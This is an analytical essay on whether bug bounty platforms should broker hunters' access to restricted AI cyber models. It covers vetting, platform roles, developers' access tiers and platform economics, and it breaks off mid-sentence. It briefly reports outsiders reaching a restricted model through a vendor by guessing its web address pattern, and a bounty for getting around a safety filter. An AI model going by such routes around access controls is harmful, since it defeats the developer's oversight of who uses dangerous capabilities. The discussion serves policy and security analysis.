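# Bug bounty platforms as brokers of access to restricted AI models: commercial incentives, liability and contracts

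## How bug bounty platforms and restricted AI models work

A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays to an outsider who finds a security flaw in its systems and reports it privately. Companies such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti run platforms that connect organisations that want their systems tested (customers) with outside security researchers (hunters). A hunter usually earns money only for findings that the customer accepts, not for time spent searching. The platform receives the reports, often checks them, and handles the payments.

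AI developers, the companies that train AI models and set the conditions for using them, have begun to limit their most capable hacking models to people they have some reason to trust. Platforms already know many security researchers, so a platform could vouch for its hunters or give them access directly. Whether an AI developer should rely on a platform for this depends partly on what the platform learns about people through its ordinary business.

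### One bug report, from the rules to the payment

Suppose a hunter notices that changing one digit in a web address on a retailer's site brings up another shopper's order. The retailer is a customer of a bug bounty platform and has published its programme rules there. Such rules typically set out which systems hunters may test (the scope), which methods the customer forbids, and how much it pays for flaws of each severity. Many also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against hunters who keep to the rules.

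Under GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, hunters who try to get around the site's access controls must use their own accounts. GitHub also recommends that they attach their HackerOne email address to those accounts, because this helps its staff tell bounty research from a possible attack. Even a company that has invited the testing has trouble recognising a hunter from behaviour alone.

The hunter writes down the steps that expose the other shopper's order, adds evidence, and submits the report. If the customer pays for triage, the platform's checking service, the platform looks at the report first. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes an AI system that assesses a new report within about 5 to 15 minutes. The system can close the report as spam or as a duplicate, ask the hunter for more information, or route the report to human staff. A human analyst who finds the report valid then writes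 a summary for the customer and suggests a severity rating, along with an award based on the customer's price table. HackerOne's *Report States* says the severity can still change when the customer's team reviews the report. The sequence is much the same on other platforms. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons*, for example, describes a triage team that tries to reproduce the flaw before forwarding the report.

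HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives two to four business days for checking, another four to ten days for the customer's review, and payment about two weeks after submission, though HackerOne labels these figures as placeholders. The customer then repairs the flaw. The customer also largely controls publication. It can let reports become public after a waiting period, require its explicit consent, or switch disclosure off.

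According to HackerOne's *Receiving Payments*, a hunter needs a verified identity, a payment method and a tax form to collect the money. The name on the tax form must match the identity check, and HackerOne's *Tax Forms* doesn't allow hunters to transfer a profile or send a reward to a third party. Once a hunter has completed these steps, the platform can connect a pseudonymous account to a real, taxable person.

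The customer has a contract with the platform, and the hunter accepts the platform's terms when signing up. The programme also creates a direct relationship between the customer and the hunter. Under an older version of HackerOne's terms for hunters, any contract about a programme is between the customer and the hunter only (HackerOne, 2023). In the version that took effect on May 11, 2026, HackerOne (2026) still defines a hunter as an independent third party. So although the retailer pays HackerOne, and HackerOne's analysts may well have approved the finding, the hunter is not on HackerOne's staff and does not act on its behalf.

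### Public and private programmes

*Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) distinguishes public programmes, which any researcher on the platform can join, from private ones, which admit only selected researchers. Every programme on HackerOne starts private and may stay that way, mostly to limit workload. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* warns customers that the number of reports can jump five- to tenfold when a programme opens to everyone.

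Private programmes matter here because the platform has to choose who takes part. HackerOne's *Invitations* describes how it does this. The customer sets a target number of valid reports for every 30 days, and HackerOne recommends starting with five. Software sends invitations until reports reach that rate, then pauses. To be invited, a hunter needs an established reputation score, a non-negative signal score (a measure of how reliably the hunter's reports prove valid) and no conduct violations. The customer can add conditions, such as an identity check, a background check or a limit on countries. Among the hunters who qualify, the software prioritises those it rates as likely to find something.

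HackerOne uses this system to decide which strangers may probe a company's defences, drawing on a pool that it counts in the millions. HackerOne built the system to produce valid reports, so a skilled hunter with a clean record would score well even if they also committed crimes.

Customers have started using the same records to control entry to programmes in other ways. When GitHub (2026) restructured its bounty programme in July, it set a threshold based on a hunter's record. Newcomers below it can still make up to four submissions through HackerOne to prove their ability. GitHub wanted to keep the volume of reports manageable, which is again a concern about quality rather than crime.

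One hunter, who had reported flaws through both Bugcrowd and HackerOne, argued in *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it?* (2018) that private programmes help the platforms' profits and otherwise do harm. He objected that hunters generally could not discuss what they found in a private programme, or even mention that the programme existed. This is one person's view and it is eight years old. Where such secrecy applies, only the platform and the customers concerned can see part of a hunter's working history, so an AI developer that looks up the hunter's public profile will see less than the platform does.

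### What a platform knows about a hunter

A platform holds three main kinds of information about a hunter: account activity, a record of findings and conduct, and identity documents. Identity documents used to be needed mainly for payment. HackerOne's *ID Verification* now requires every hunter to pass an identity check before submitting anything to a paid programme. Baran, writing in Cyber Security News, also distinguishes the older payment checks from the new condition on submitting. Anyone can still report a flaw through an unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme without an identity check.

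Veriff, an outside firm, checks a government-issued document and sometimes asks for a selfie. The verification lasts 12 months, and each person may verify only one profile. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* describes a similar requirement for most of its managed bounty programmes. Bugcrowd says the requirement is meant to reduce low-quality reports from new or rotating accounts.

HackerOne vets some hunters further. Members of HackerOne Clear have passed a criminal background check as well as the identity check, and have earned at least $15,000 in bounties. Some programmes also require them to prove their residency or citizenship to HackerOne. According to HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement*, hunters in these programmes often receive credentials or greater internal access. This is probably the closest thing in the ordinary bounty business to giving someone access to a powerful AI model,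 because the platform already helps decide, through its vetting, who can use systems that outsiders cannot normally reach.

All this is useful but limited evidence. An identity document helps the platform find a hunter after something has gone wrong. A record of accepted findings is good evidence of skill and some evidence of patience with rules. Neither shows what a hunter does elsewhere, such as whether someone who reports nine flaws to customers sells a tenth to a criminal group.

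### Why developers restrict some models

AI developers have the same difficulty recognising good intentions, and they have less information to work with. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or a thief who wants to break in. The model would give both the same answer. They differ in whether they have permission to test the code and in what they do next, but the request shows neither. Security researchers call such a request dual-use.

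The usual safeguards work on the request. A developer trains the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords, and runs automated monitors, called classifiers, to detect suspicious activity. Dual-use requests are harder to handle because strict settings stop both thieves and the hunter who wants to confirm that the retailer's order pages are leaking data, while looser settings help both.

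Developers therefore now judge the person asking as well as the request. A restricted model is an AI model, or a less guarded setting of one, that only approved users may use for security work. A recent example is *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026, and trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is offering it first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that malicious users could make cyberattacks much more powerful with it.

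Anthropic and OpenAI run the two most relevant schemes for approving users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives verified security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer interruptions from its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, Daybreak, includes a similar scheme that gives approved users fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. Both companies sort approved users into tiers and limit individual applicants to a lower tier.

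These schemes have given Anthropic and OpenAI considerable influence over who can defend what. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, from June 2026, describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for access, and notes that selective access also lets the developers earn money from models they consider dangerous. CyberScoop quotes a statement from OpenAI that it does not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves. A developer that means this needs either a reliable, inexpensive test that it can apply to everyone or help from someone who already knows the applicants.

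### The platform as a broker

A broker here is an intermediary whose judgement or systems help decide who can use a restricted model. A bug bounty platform seems well suited to this role because it has verified many of its hunters' identities, has years of their work on file, and already selects people for sensitive programmes. Hunters can apply to Anthropic directly, but the platform's records still play a part, because Anthropic tells applicants to make sure the links to their evidence work, including links to bug bounty profiles.

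Platforms could also build on their existing relationships with AI developers, who are themselves customers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a programme with HackerOne that gave hunters early access to a new filter against questions about weapons of mass destruction, and offered up to $25,000 for a verified way around it. HackerOne is also listed as a partner in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, where it uses OpenAI's cyber models inside its own product to help customers find and repair flaws. OpenAI does not let its partners pass the underlying models on to their customers (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Giving thousands of independent hunters access because a platform vouched for them would go well beyond these arrangements.

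A platform's commercial interests may affect its judgment about which hunters should get access to a restricted model. The platform sells the work of a crowd, so it benefits from a large and active one and can lose income by turning away a productive hunter. AI developers can bring in money too. HackerOne, for example, sells AI red teaming, the adversarial testing of AI models, alongside its bounty service. The effect of this second source of income is unclear, because a platform that hopes to keep a developer as a customer has reason both to be careful with the developer's model and to keep quiet about a hunter it should never have recommended.

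The other doubt concerns responsibility, because platforms' contracts include disclaimers, terms stating that a party is not responsible for something. Under HackerOne's customer terms (HackerOne, 2025), a customer's only legal remedy for a hunter's conduct is a claim against that hunter, unless HackerOne has expressly agreed otherwise in writing. This may be tolerable for an ordinary bounty programme, since the customer invited the testing and can limit its scope. But if a hunter admitted under similar terms misused an AI model, the developer might be able to pursue only that hunter, who may live abroad and have no money. The developer could try to negotiate a written exception.

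Marlow, a fictional AI developer, has a restricted model that can find a software flaw and build a working attack to prove it. Quarry, a fictional bug bounty platform, sends Marlow a list of 2,000 hunters who have each passed an identity check and have at least one accepted finding on record. Quarry proposes that Marlow give them all access on its recommendation.

The offer appeals to Marlow because independent hunters look at software that Marlow's corporate users ignore, and because checking all 2,000 of them itself, at an hour each, would take one member of staff about a year. But Marlow has never dealt with any of these people. If one of them used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have had no say in the arrangement and no contract with Marlow or Quarry. The proposal also does not specify whether the hunters would prompt the model themselves or send their requests to Quarry's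 staff, and Marlow cannot judge the rest of the offer until it knows.

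## Deciding what the platform is asked to do

Quarry wants Marlow to admit 2,000 hunters "on its recommendation", which leaves open who would decide. Marlow could treat the list as background information and check every name itself, or it could give Quarry a block of accounts to hand out. To tell such arrangements apart, Marlow needs to know who makes the final decision about each hunter, who holds the credentials (the logins or keys that open the model), who sees the logs of what people asked the model, and who can cut off access.

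### Four possible roles

In its most limited role, the platform supplies evidence. A hunter applies to the AI developer, and the platform confirms facts from its records, for instance that it checked the hunter's passport in March and that customers have accepted 14 of the hunter's reports. The developer considers this with whatever else it knows and decides whether to grant access. The platform may never learn the outcome. If the developer approves the hunter, it opens an account, keeps the logs and can later close the account.

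A platform that refers applicants selects the hunters it considers suitable and recommends them to the developer. The developer still issues the accounts, sees the logs and can withdraw access. It also formally makes the final decision, but its actual control over who gets access depends on how often it rejects a referral. A developer that checks each referral and turns down one in five is using the platform to find candidates. However the contract describes the arrangement, the platform is making the decision if the developer approves every referral without reviewing it.

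In an operated service, the platform runs the model and hunters receive only the results. A hunter who suspects a flaw in a retailer's order pages would send the details to an analyst at the platform, who would check that the retailer allows the test, run the model, and return any confirmed finding. The model's developer approves the platform, which then chooses which hunters and requests to serve. The developer can log every prompt, but only the platform knows which hunter was behind each one, because its staff submit them all.

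Under pass-through access, the platform admits hunters, who prompt the model themselves. The platform would probably hold a main account with the developer and give each hunter a login under it. The developer could block a single hunter only if the platform attached a stable identifier to each person. Otherwise a blocked hunter could return under a new login, and the developer would have to tolerate the misuse or cut off everyone on the platform.

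The table shows the likely division of control in each role. A contract can change that division, for example by requiring the platform to pass on hunters' names.

| Role | Who makes the final decision | Who holds the credentials | Who sees the logs | Who can cut access off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | AI developer | Hunter | AI developer | AI developer |
| Referring applicants | AI developer, from the platform's list | Hunter | AI developer | AI developer |
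| Operated service | Platform, for each hunter and request | Platform's staff | Both, but only the platform knows which hunter asked | Platform for one hunter; AI developer for the whole platform |
| Pass-through access | Platform | Platform, with a login for each hunter | Both, but the platform may keep the names | Platform for one hunter; AI developer for the whole platform, or for one hunter it can identify |

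### How much trust each role requires

The more decisions the developer delegates, the more it has to trust the platform. A developer that takes only evidence relies on the platform's records being accurate and current, and it can check some of them against a public profile. With referrals, it also relies on the platform to have good reasons for choosing the hunters it refers, and to mention any problems it knows about. With an operated service, it also relies on the platform's security and on the judgement of the analysts who handle each request. With pass-through access, it relies on the platform to keep out people who shouldn't have access and, if that fails, to help find whoever misused the model.

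An operated service demands more of the platform than a referral does, but it reduces the danger from hunters because it lets them do less. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious person with direct access can try to steer a model towards harmful uses, whereas someone who receives only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert, has far less room to do so. A developer that trusts a platform's staff but knows little about its hunters might therefore prefer an operated service to referrals.

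This argument is weaker for hunters than for the users Anthropic had in mind. Its example is a tool that suggests patches, and a patch for one's own code is not much use for breaking into someone else's. Hunters examine other organisations' systems and often want proof that an attack works. If an operated service returned that proof for a system the hunter had no permission to test, it would have worked out how to attack that system for them. The platform's analysts would therefore have to check permission for every target. This would be fairly easy for the platform's own customers, whose programme rules the analysts can look up, and much harder for anyone else.

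An operated service is also expensive to run properly. If each of Quarry's 2,000 hunters sent two requests a week and each request took an analyst 15 minutes, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, enough for 25 full-time staff. An overstretched team might paste hunters' requests straight into the model and send back the output. This would effectively be pass-through access, but worse, because the developer couldn't tell the hunters apart.

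Any intermediary that holds credentials or has its own connection to the model also creates another way for unauthorized users to reach it. According to daily.dev's *Unauthorized users reportedly gain access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, a group on Discord reached Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, through a third-party vendor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from the pattern of Anthropic's web addresses. Anthropic said no systems were affected. A vendor can have this problem even if it is excellent at judging security researchers. A platform that only supplies evidence or refers applicants avoids it because it needs no connection to the model.

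### What Anthropic's rules allow

Anthropic updated its Cyber Verification Program on October 6, 2026, replacing a single level of access with three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming reported vulnerabilities. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and developing exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). Specialized Access covers authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Extortion, the mass destruction of data and some other activities remain forbidden in every tier.

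Individuals, including hunters, can apply only for Defense Access. They must prove their identity and describe their work, and their evidence can include a bounty profile. A platform therefore already plays the most modest of the four roles, but only passively, through what the profile makes public. The published procedure does not use the platform's private notes on the hunter's conduct.

A referral wouldn't save these hunters much time, because Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, and high demand is currently slowing reviews. A platform might help more at that tier, but Anthropic accepts only organisations there.

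Anthropic's approval for "internal use" includes bounty research that a hunter does independently and within a programme's rules. Security work for a client counts as external use, which needs separate approval. A hunter with Defense Access could therefore use the model to confirm a flaw for a bounty, but would probably lack permission to use it for a test that a platform had sold to a customer.

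A platform could not easily solve this by adding hunters to its own account. For Red Team Access, Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users, who must belong to the team named in the application. The organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and provides company accounts and controlled devices. Independent hunters working on their own laptops are unlikely to fit these conditions. Defense Access has no default limit on an organisation's users, but the approval covers security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and hunters mostly test other people's. An organisation that relies on outside testers also cannot bring them in under its own Red Team approval, because Anthropic expects the testing firm to apply for itself.

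Users of other companies' software built on Claude can apply for access in a way that looks more like a referral. The company gives the user an enrolment link, and the user then links the account and applies to Anthropic. A bug bounty platform with a suitable product might be able to offer this to its hunters. The link is not a recommendation, though, and Anthropic still reviews each application.

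Companies that want to use their own approval to serve others must apply under the external-use rules. Anthropic recognises three types:

- In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude on a customer's behalf. The customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool that the company has built, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these at the Defense Access level and requires data retention.
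- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as one that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for these.

Each service or product needs its own approval, and the company must also accept a contract called the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. A platform could seek approval for an operated service as a managed service. Pass-through access would most likely count as an unconstrained product, so a platform would have no way to apply for it. Anthropic approves each user of the enrolment link individually, whereas under pass-through access the platform's approval would have to cover people Anthropic had never assessed.

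### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI draws the line in much the same place. Its Daybreak suite has two tiers of trusted access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, with looser safeguards on general-purpose models. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI notes that some may hold Red as an exception. Organisations with Red still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

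Individual applicants for Blue must pass an identity check, have an eligible paid plan and own a physical security key that connects to their device. OpenAI warns that completing these steps does not guarantee approval.

When OpenAI launched the Blue and Red tiers in August, it measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and OpenAI loosens them only for organisations with Red. An independent hunter who wants help building a difficult exploit therefore has a reason to look for a broker.

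These figures measure willingness to answer, so they don't show how many more flaws a hunter would find. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) quotes researchers at Vidoc Security Lab, a startup, who used public models to search open-source software for flaws and reported results similar to those of Mythos. They concluded that the main difficulty was shifting from getting access to a model to checking and repairing what it finds. That was in April, and both the public and the restricted models have changed since. Still, Marlow should not assume that hunters can accomplish nothing without its restricted model.

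According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI first verifies a business and confirms which tier it may use, and the organisation's administrators then switch on access for approved users, groups or projects. OpenAI restricts this access to the organisation's internal security work and excludes security services offered to outsiders. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests through OpenAI's programming interface only from listed internet addresses, which is awkward for hunters spread around the world. Under ordinary Daybreak access, an organisation may not resell access, relay other people's requests (proxying) or give third parties access in any other way.

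Companies that want to use the models to serve customers have to join OpenAI's partner programme, which offers two routes. Partners can build approved capabilities into a product with limited functions, or they can provide a managed service in which their own trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. Partners may have Blue or Red access, depending on the work. OpenAI mentions identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight as possible safeguards. Partners may not pass the models on, so both routes are forms of operated service.

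### What platforms do now

In September, HackerOne (2026) announced that it was making OpenAI's cyber models available in three of its products, H1 Code Security Audit, H1 Code and H1 Remediation. Customers choose whether to switch the models on. HackerOne described its hunters as a separate layer of protection that complements the AI, and did not mention giving them access to the models. HackerOne therefore already runs something like an operated service, but for its paying customers.

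Its arrangement with Anthropic is narrower still. In July, HackerOne joined Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive work (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne is only an approved user here. It said it would use Claude Mythos 5 only to improve the security of its own infrastructure and products, and was not applying the model to customers' programmes. In both cases, an AI developer trusted HackerOne as a company, which is some evidence about its security and staff but little evidence about how well it would choose hunters.

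Patch the Planet looked more likely to offer pass-through access because the initiative combines OpenAI's cyber models, outside researchers and HackerOne. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the company created the initiative with Trail of Bits, a security firm, to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Trail of Bits assigned engineers to work full-time with GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, across 19 projects. The engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to the project's maintainers.

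This is how an operated service is supposed to work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues after the first week. The firm had cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the work. OpenAI acknowledges that the models produce many false positives, which the engineers had to filter out. A platform that promised a similar service to thousands of hunters would need a great many analysts, or would have to accept far fewer requests.

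HackerOne mostly handles flaws after someone has found them. *Patch the Planet*, HackerOne's announcement by Sherrets and Singh, describes the company's job as providing a shared system for receiving, checking and tracking reports. OpenAI describes a slightly broader role, in which HackerOne and another security firm, Calif, help with triage, disclosure and some additional searching for flaws. OpenAI also writes that security researchers in the initiative receive its models, and those researchers could in principle include hunters recruited through HackerOne. But neither company mentions any such recruits, and the outside researchers whom OpenAI describes using its tools work for Trail of Bits or Calif.

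Bugcrowd has not announced pass-through access either. Its *The role of Mythos and AI models in offensive security* reports that 82% of the company's researchers use AI to work faster. Bugcrowd requires identity checks and has responded by limiting submissions and banning accounts that mass-produce reports. Hunters evidently have plenty of interest in AI but seem to be getting their models elsewhere.

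The closest precedent is probably the HackerOne programme that gave hunters early access to Anthropic's new filter. However, Anthropic invited them to attack its own safeguards, whereas hunters would use a restricted hacking model on other people's systems.

No bug bounty platform has been confirmed to give hunters pass-through access to a restricted model. Smaller platforms such as Intigriti, YesWeHack and Synack may have made their own arrangements, and any of these companies could be running a private trial. On the public evidence, though, pass-through access is still a proposal, and a developer that adopts it will have no earlier examples to learn from.

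### What Quarry is proposing

Marlow asks Quarry which role it has in mind. Quarry answers that its hunters would prompt the model themselves. Quarry would hold one main account with Marlow, give each hunter a login, and decide whom to admit after the initial 2,000. Marlow would see every prompt labeled with the hunter's number, while Quarry would keep the list that matches numbers to names. Either company could suspend a number, but only Quarry could tell whether a suspended hunter had returned under a new number.

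This is pass-through access, even though Quarry's letter calls it a recommendation. Marlow suggests an operated service instead. Quarry objects that it cannot afford 25 analysts and that its best hunters won't wait in a queue for answers. Marlow could also ask for referrals and vet each hunter directly, but the checking would still take about a year. Marlow agrees only to assess the pass-through proposal, and asks Quarry how it would make money from the hunters it admits.

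## Tracing how the platform earns its money

Quarry replies that hunters would pay nothing to use the model. Quarry would keep charging customers a fee on each reward paid to hunters, and it hopes the extra findings will help it sell more subscriptions. To judge this answer, Marlow needs to know roughly how much a platform earns from each source and whose departure would hurt it most.

### Subscriptions, fees and managed testing

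A platform can charge its customers a fee to use it, a percentage of the rewards they give hunters, and a fee for people to run programmes or carry out tests for them.

Platforms mostly keep their subscription prices private. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, lists a 12-month contract for HackerOne's platform at $500,000, plus a "rewards overage fee" that depends on usage. Buyers can also ask for a private quote, and the list price may include an allowance for rewards, so it is a poor guide to what a typical customer pays.

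HackerOne is more open about its fee on rewards. Under its *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2024), the customer pays HackerOne 20% on top of each monetary reward, unless the order form sets another rate. If the retailer with the leaking order pages pays the hunter $500, it owes HackerOne another $100.

Customers can run their own programmes or have HackerOne manage them. HackerOne also sells penetration tests, code audits by a pool of more than 600 vetted engineers, and short testing contests. In April it added H1 Validation, which helps customers identify which reported flaws attackers could exploit. Much of this work needs a small, carefully chosen group of people, so a platform could expand it without admitting many more hunters.

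HackerOne's programmes paid hunters $81 million in the year to June 2025, or almost $42,000 per active programme, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. At the standard rate, a rough estimate of HackerOne's fee income from these payouts is $16.2 million, or $8,400 per programme. The true figure is probably lower because large customers can negotiate. Subscriptions and managed services would bring in more than the fee if the average active programme paid more than $700 a month for them. That seems very likely because HackerOne sells to large enterprises, but it is an inference.

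The fee income also depends heavily on a few customers. The 100 largest programmes paid $51 million of the $81 million, and the ten largest paid $21.6 million, according to Red Hot Cyber. At the standard rate, those ten would generate an average of $432,000 each in fees a year. Customers of that size can run their own programmes, as Google does. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports awards of over $17 million to more than 700 researchers. A platform charging 20% on those awards would have collected about $3.4 million.

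### What one hunter brings in

Suppose a hunter earns $1,500 a year. At 20%, the platform receives $300 in fees, before costs.

This is a plausible income for someone who hunts occasionally. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, collected public records of about 124,000 reports on HackerOne from 2014 to 2021. About 19% showed a cash payment, with a median of $300 and a mean of $1,047. The hunter in the example would need five payments a year at the median amount.

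Some hunters earn far more. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* describes an old HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 hunters. About 12% of them made $20,000 a year, and about 3% made $100,000 or more. A hunter earning $100,000 would bring the platform $20,000 in fees, about as much as 67 hunters earning $1,500 each.

The platform also has to check the reports that earn nothing. In April, HackerOne said that about 25% of the findings it received were confirmed as exploitable. If the hunter had the same success rate, five paid reports would mean 20 submissions. The $300 would then leave $15 per report for checking it, answering questions, and handling identity and payment. That would pay for 20 minutes of an analyst's time at $45 an hour.

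This calculation is rough, and it leaves out the separate fees many customers pay for triage, but it suggests that an ordinary hunter earns the platform little or nothing from the fee alone. A platform that wants thousands of such hunters probably values them mostly for their effect on customers.

### How customers and hunters attract each other

A bug bounty platform is what economists call a two-sided market, in which each group of users attracts the other. Hunters have reason to join a platform with many customers, because each customer's programme gives them another chance to find something and their public record counts across all the programmes. Customers have reason to choose a platform with many capable hunters.

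Wachs argues that platforms made this market workable by helping hunters and companies trust each other. A hunter who approached a company directly could not know whether it would pay fairly, ignore the report or call the police, and the company could not easily tell what a stranger's report was worth. Platforms gave both sides public track records and a standard procedure.

Hunters and customers also develop lasting relationships. Wachs found that hunters with at least two reports in a year averaged between two and three reports per organisation in the early years and nearly four by 2020 and 2021. A platform that removes a productive hunter therefore loses the fees and may also disappoint customers who depend on that person.

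HackerOne has used the size of its crowd as a selling point. Its Success Index, a set of measures for customers' programmes, included one called "hacker breadth", which HackerOne supported by citing academic research on crowds. That research is worth examining because a platform has much less reason to want a large crowd if a small one finds as much.

### Whether a larger crowd finds more

The study HackerOne cited is *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016). Its title refers to an open-source software saying that any flaw becomes easy to find if enough people look. The researchers collected reward records from 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016 and compared the number of rewarded bugs in each programme with the number of hunters taking part.

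One study found that the number of bugs rose with the number of hunters to the power of 1.10, so doubling the hunters went with about 2.14 times as many bugs. Each hunter usually found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, so programmes that found more mostly did so by attracting more people.

New findings also became rarer as programmes aged. The discovery rate was roughly proportional to a programme's age to the power of −0.4, so a programme ten times as old produced bugs at about 40% of its earlier rate. Rewards for later bugs were higher, but not by enough to offset the extra difficulty, so hunters did better by moving to new programmes. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to an existing one.

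These are correlations. A famous company with a lot of faulty software would attract many hunters and produce many bugs, even if the number of hunters made no difference. The data also consist of rewards, so they probably leave out hunters who found nothing, which would make extra hunters look more productive than they are.

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used better data, drawn from HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 monthly observations and over 50,000 valid reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, which explains the access but is also a reason for some caution about the findings.

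Sridhar and Ng mainly asked what determines how many valid reports a programme receives each month. Simply comparing report numbers with the number of new programmes could mislead, because companies may sign up when existing programmes are already doing well. Sridhar and Ng therefore used publicly reported data breaches over the previous nine months to predict how many programmes would start, since breaches might frighten companies into joining without directly changing what hunters found in other programmes.

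On this approach, new programmes had no statistically significant effect on existing ones, contrary to what Maillart and colleagues found. An earlier thesis from the same project, also called *Hacking for Good*, found that new programmes did take reports from older ones. The published paper found that reports decline as programmes age, but the thesis did not confirm this. Because the thesis and the paper differ on both points, neither result looks very secure.

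Sridhar and Ng suggest that HackerOne avoided a shortage by recruiting more hunters and persuading them to spend more time on the platform. If so, both studies imply that a platform that keeps signing up customers needs a growing supply of hunters' time, or its existing customers will receive fewer reports.

Sridhar and Ng's best-known estimate is that raising rewards by 10% brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They think the true response is probably larger, because they did not correct for reverse causation here, as they did for new programmes, and had no measure of how serious the bugs were. HackerOne's programme managers told them that newcomers care least about the size of the reward and the best hunters care more.

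If many hunters come for experience, reputation or enjoyment, access to a restricted model could be a good way to recruit them. A platform could therefore benefit from offering access before hunters found any extra bugs. Neither study tested this.

Sridhar and Ng also give some reason to doubt that bigger crowds are worth the trouble. They cite HackerOne figures showing that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. In one of their own checks, public programmes received only about one more valid report a month than private ones, compared with a median of four across programmes. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the paper's label for the variable conflicts with its definition. Still, the estimated gain is much smaller than Maillart and colleagues' curve would suggest.

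*Fixing a Hole*, a more sceptical study, examined 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and a Facebook programme over 45 months. It found that a small elite of hunters produced the most reports and the best ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) used the study to compare living off bounties to quitting one's job to play poker. Trail of Bits sells security work by its own engineers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

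But top hunters can miss flaws that others notice. In *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, Laszka, Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants looked for seven flaws in a sample of code. Nobody found all seven, but a randomly chosen half of the group would have had a 95% chance of finding them all between them. The paper also cites earlier research showing that less prominent hunters make a substantial and varied contribution as a group.

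Larger crowds probably find more bugs, mostly because they include more skilled people and more people who look in different places. The thousandth hunter may add little if 999 similar hunters have already searched the same system.

All these studies predate today's AI models, but HackerOne's recent figures show that hunters are still finding flaws worth paying for. Kara Sprague (2026), its chief executive, writes in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that hunters earned more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. She told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that payouts grew even faster in the third quarter. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show that a larger crowd caused the increase.

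Sprague defends the crowd by arguing that different people bring different ideas, while AI models tend to share blind spots. Her argument is reasonable, though she has an obvious interest in making it. It also counts against part of Quarry's proposal, because if 2,000 hunters all relied on Marlow's model, their searches might become more alike and the crowd would lose some of the variety that makes it valuable.

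### The cost of checking reports

Platforms had trouble with bad reports long before AI. Laszka and colleagues cite invalid-report rates of 35% to 55% on different platforms. AI has made it much easier to write a report that looks convincing, and someone still has to check it.

HackerOne's submissions rose 76% in a year, reaching a record in March 2026. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) cites a later HackerOne figure of 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year before. Payouts rose more slowly. If submissions grew by 76% and payouts by 26%, the average submission generated about 28% less in rewards, and therefore in fees. This is approximate because the two growth figures cover slightly different periods.

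Checking reports has become a bottleneck. One HackerOne customer complained on AWS Marketplace in October that triage often missed its deadlines by months. HackerOne has hired more staff and automated more of the checking. Sprague says the company also now gives priority to reports from hunters with strong records, and that other hunters wait longer as a result.

Some customers have gone further:

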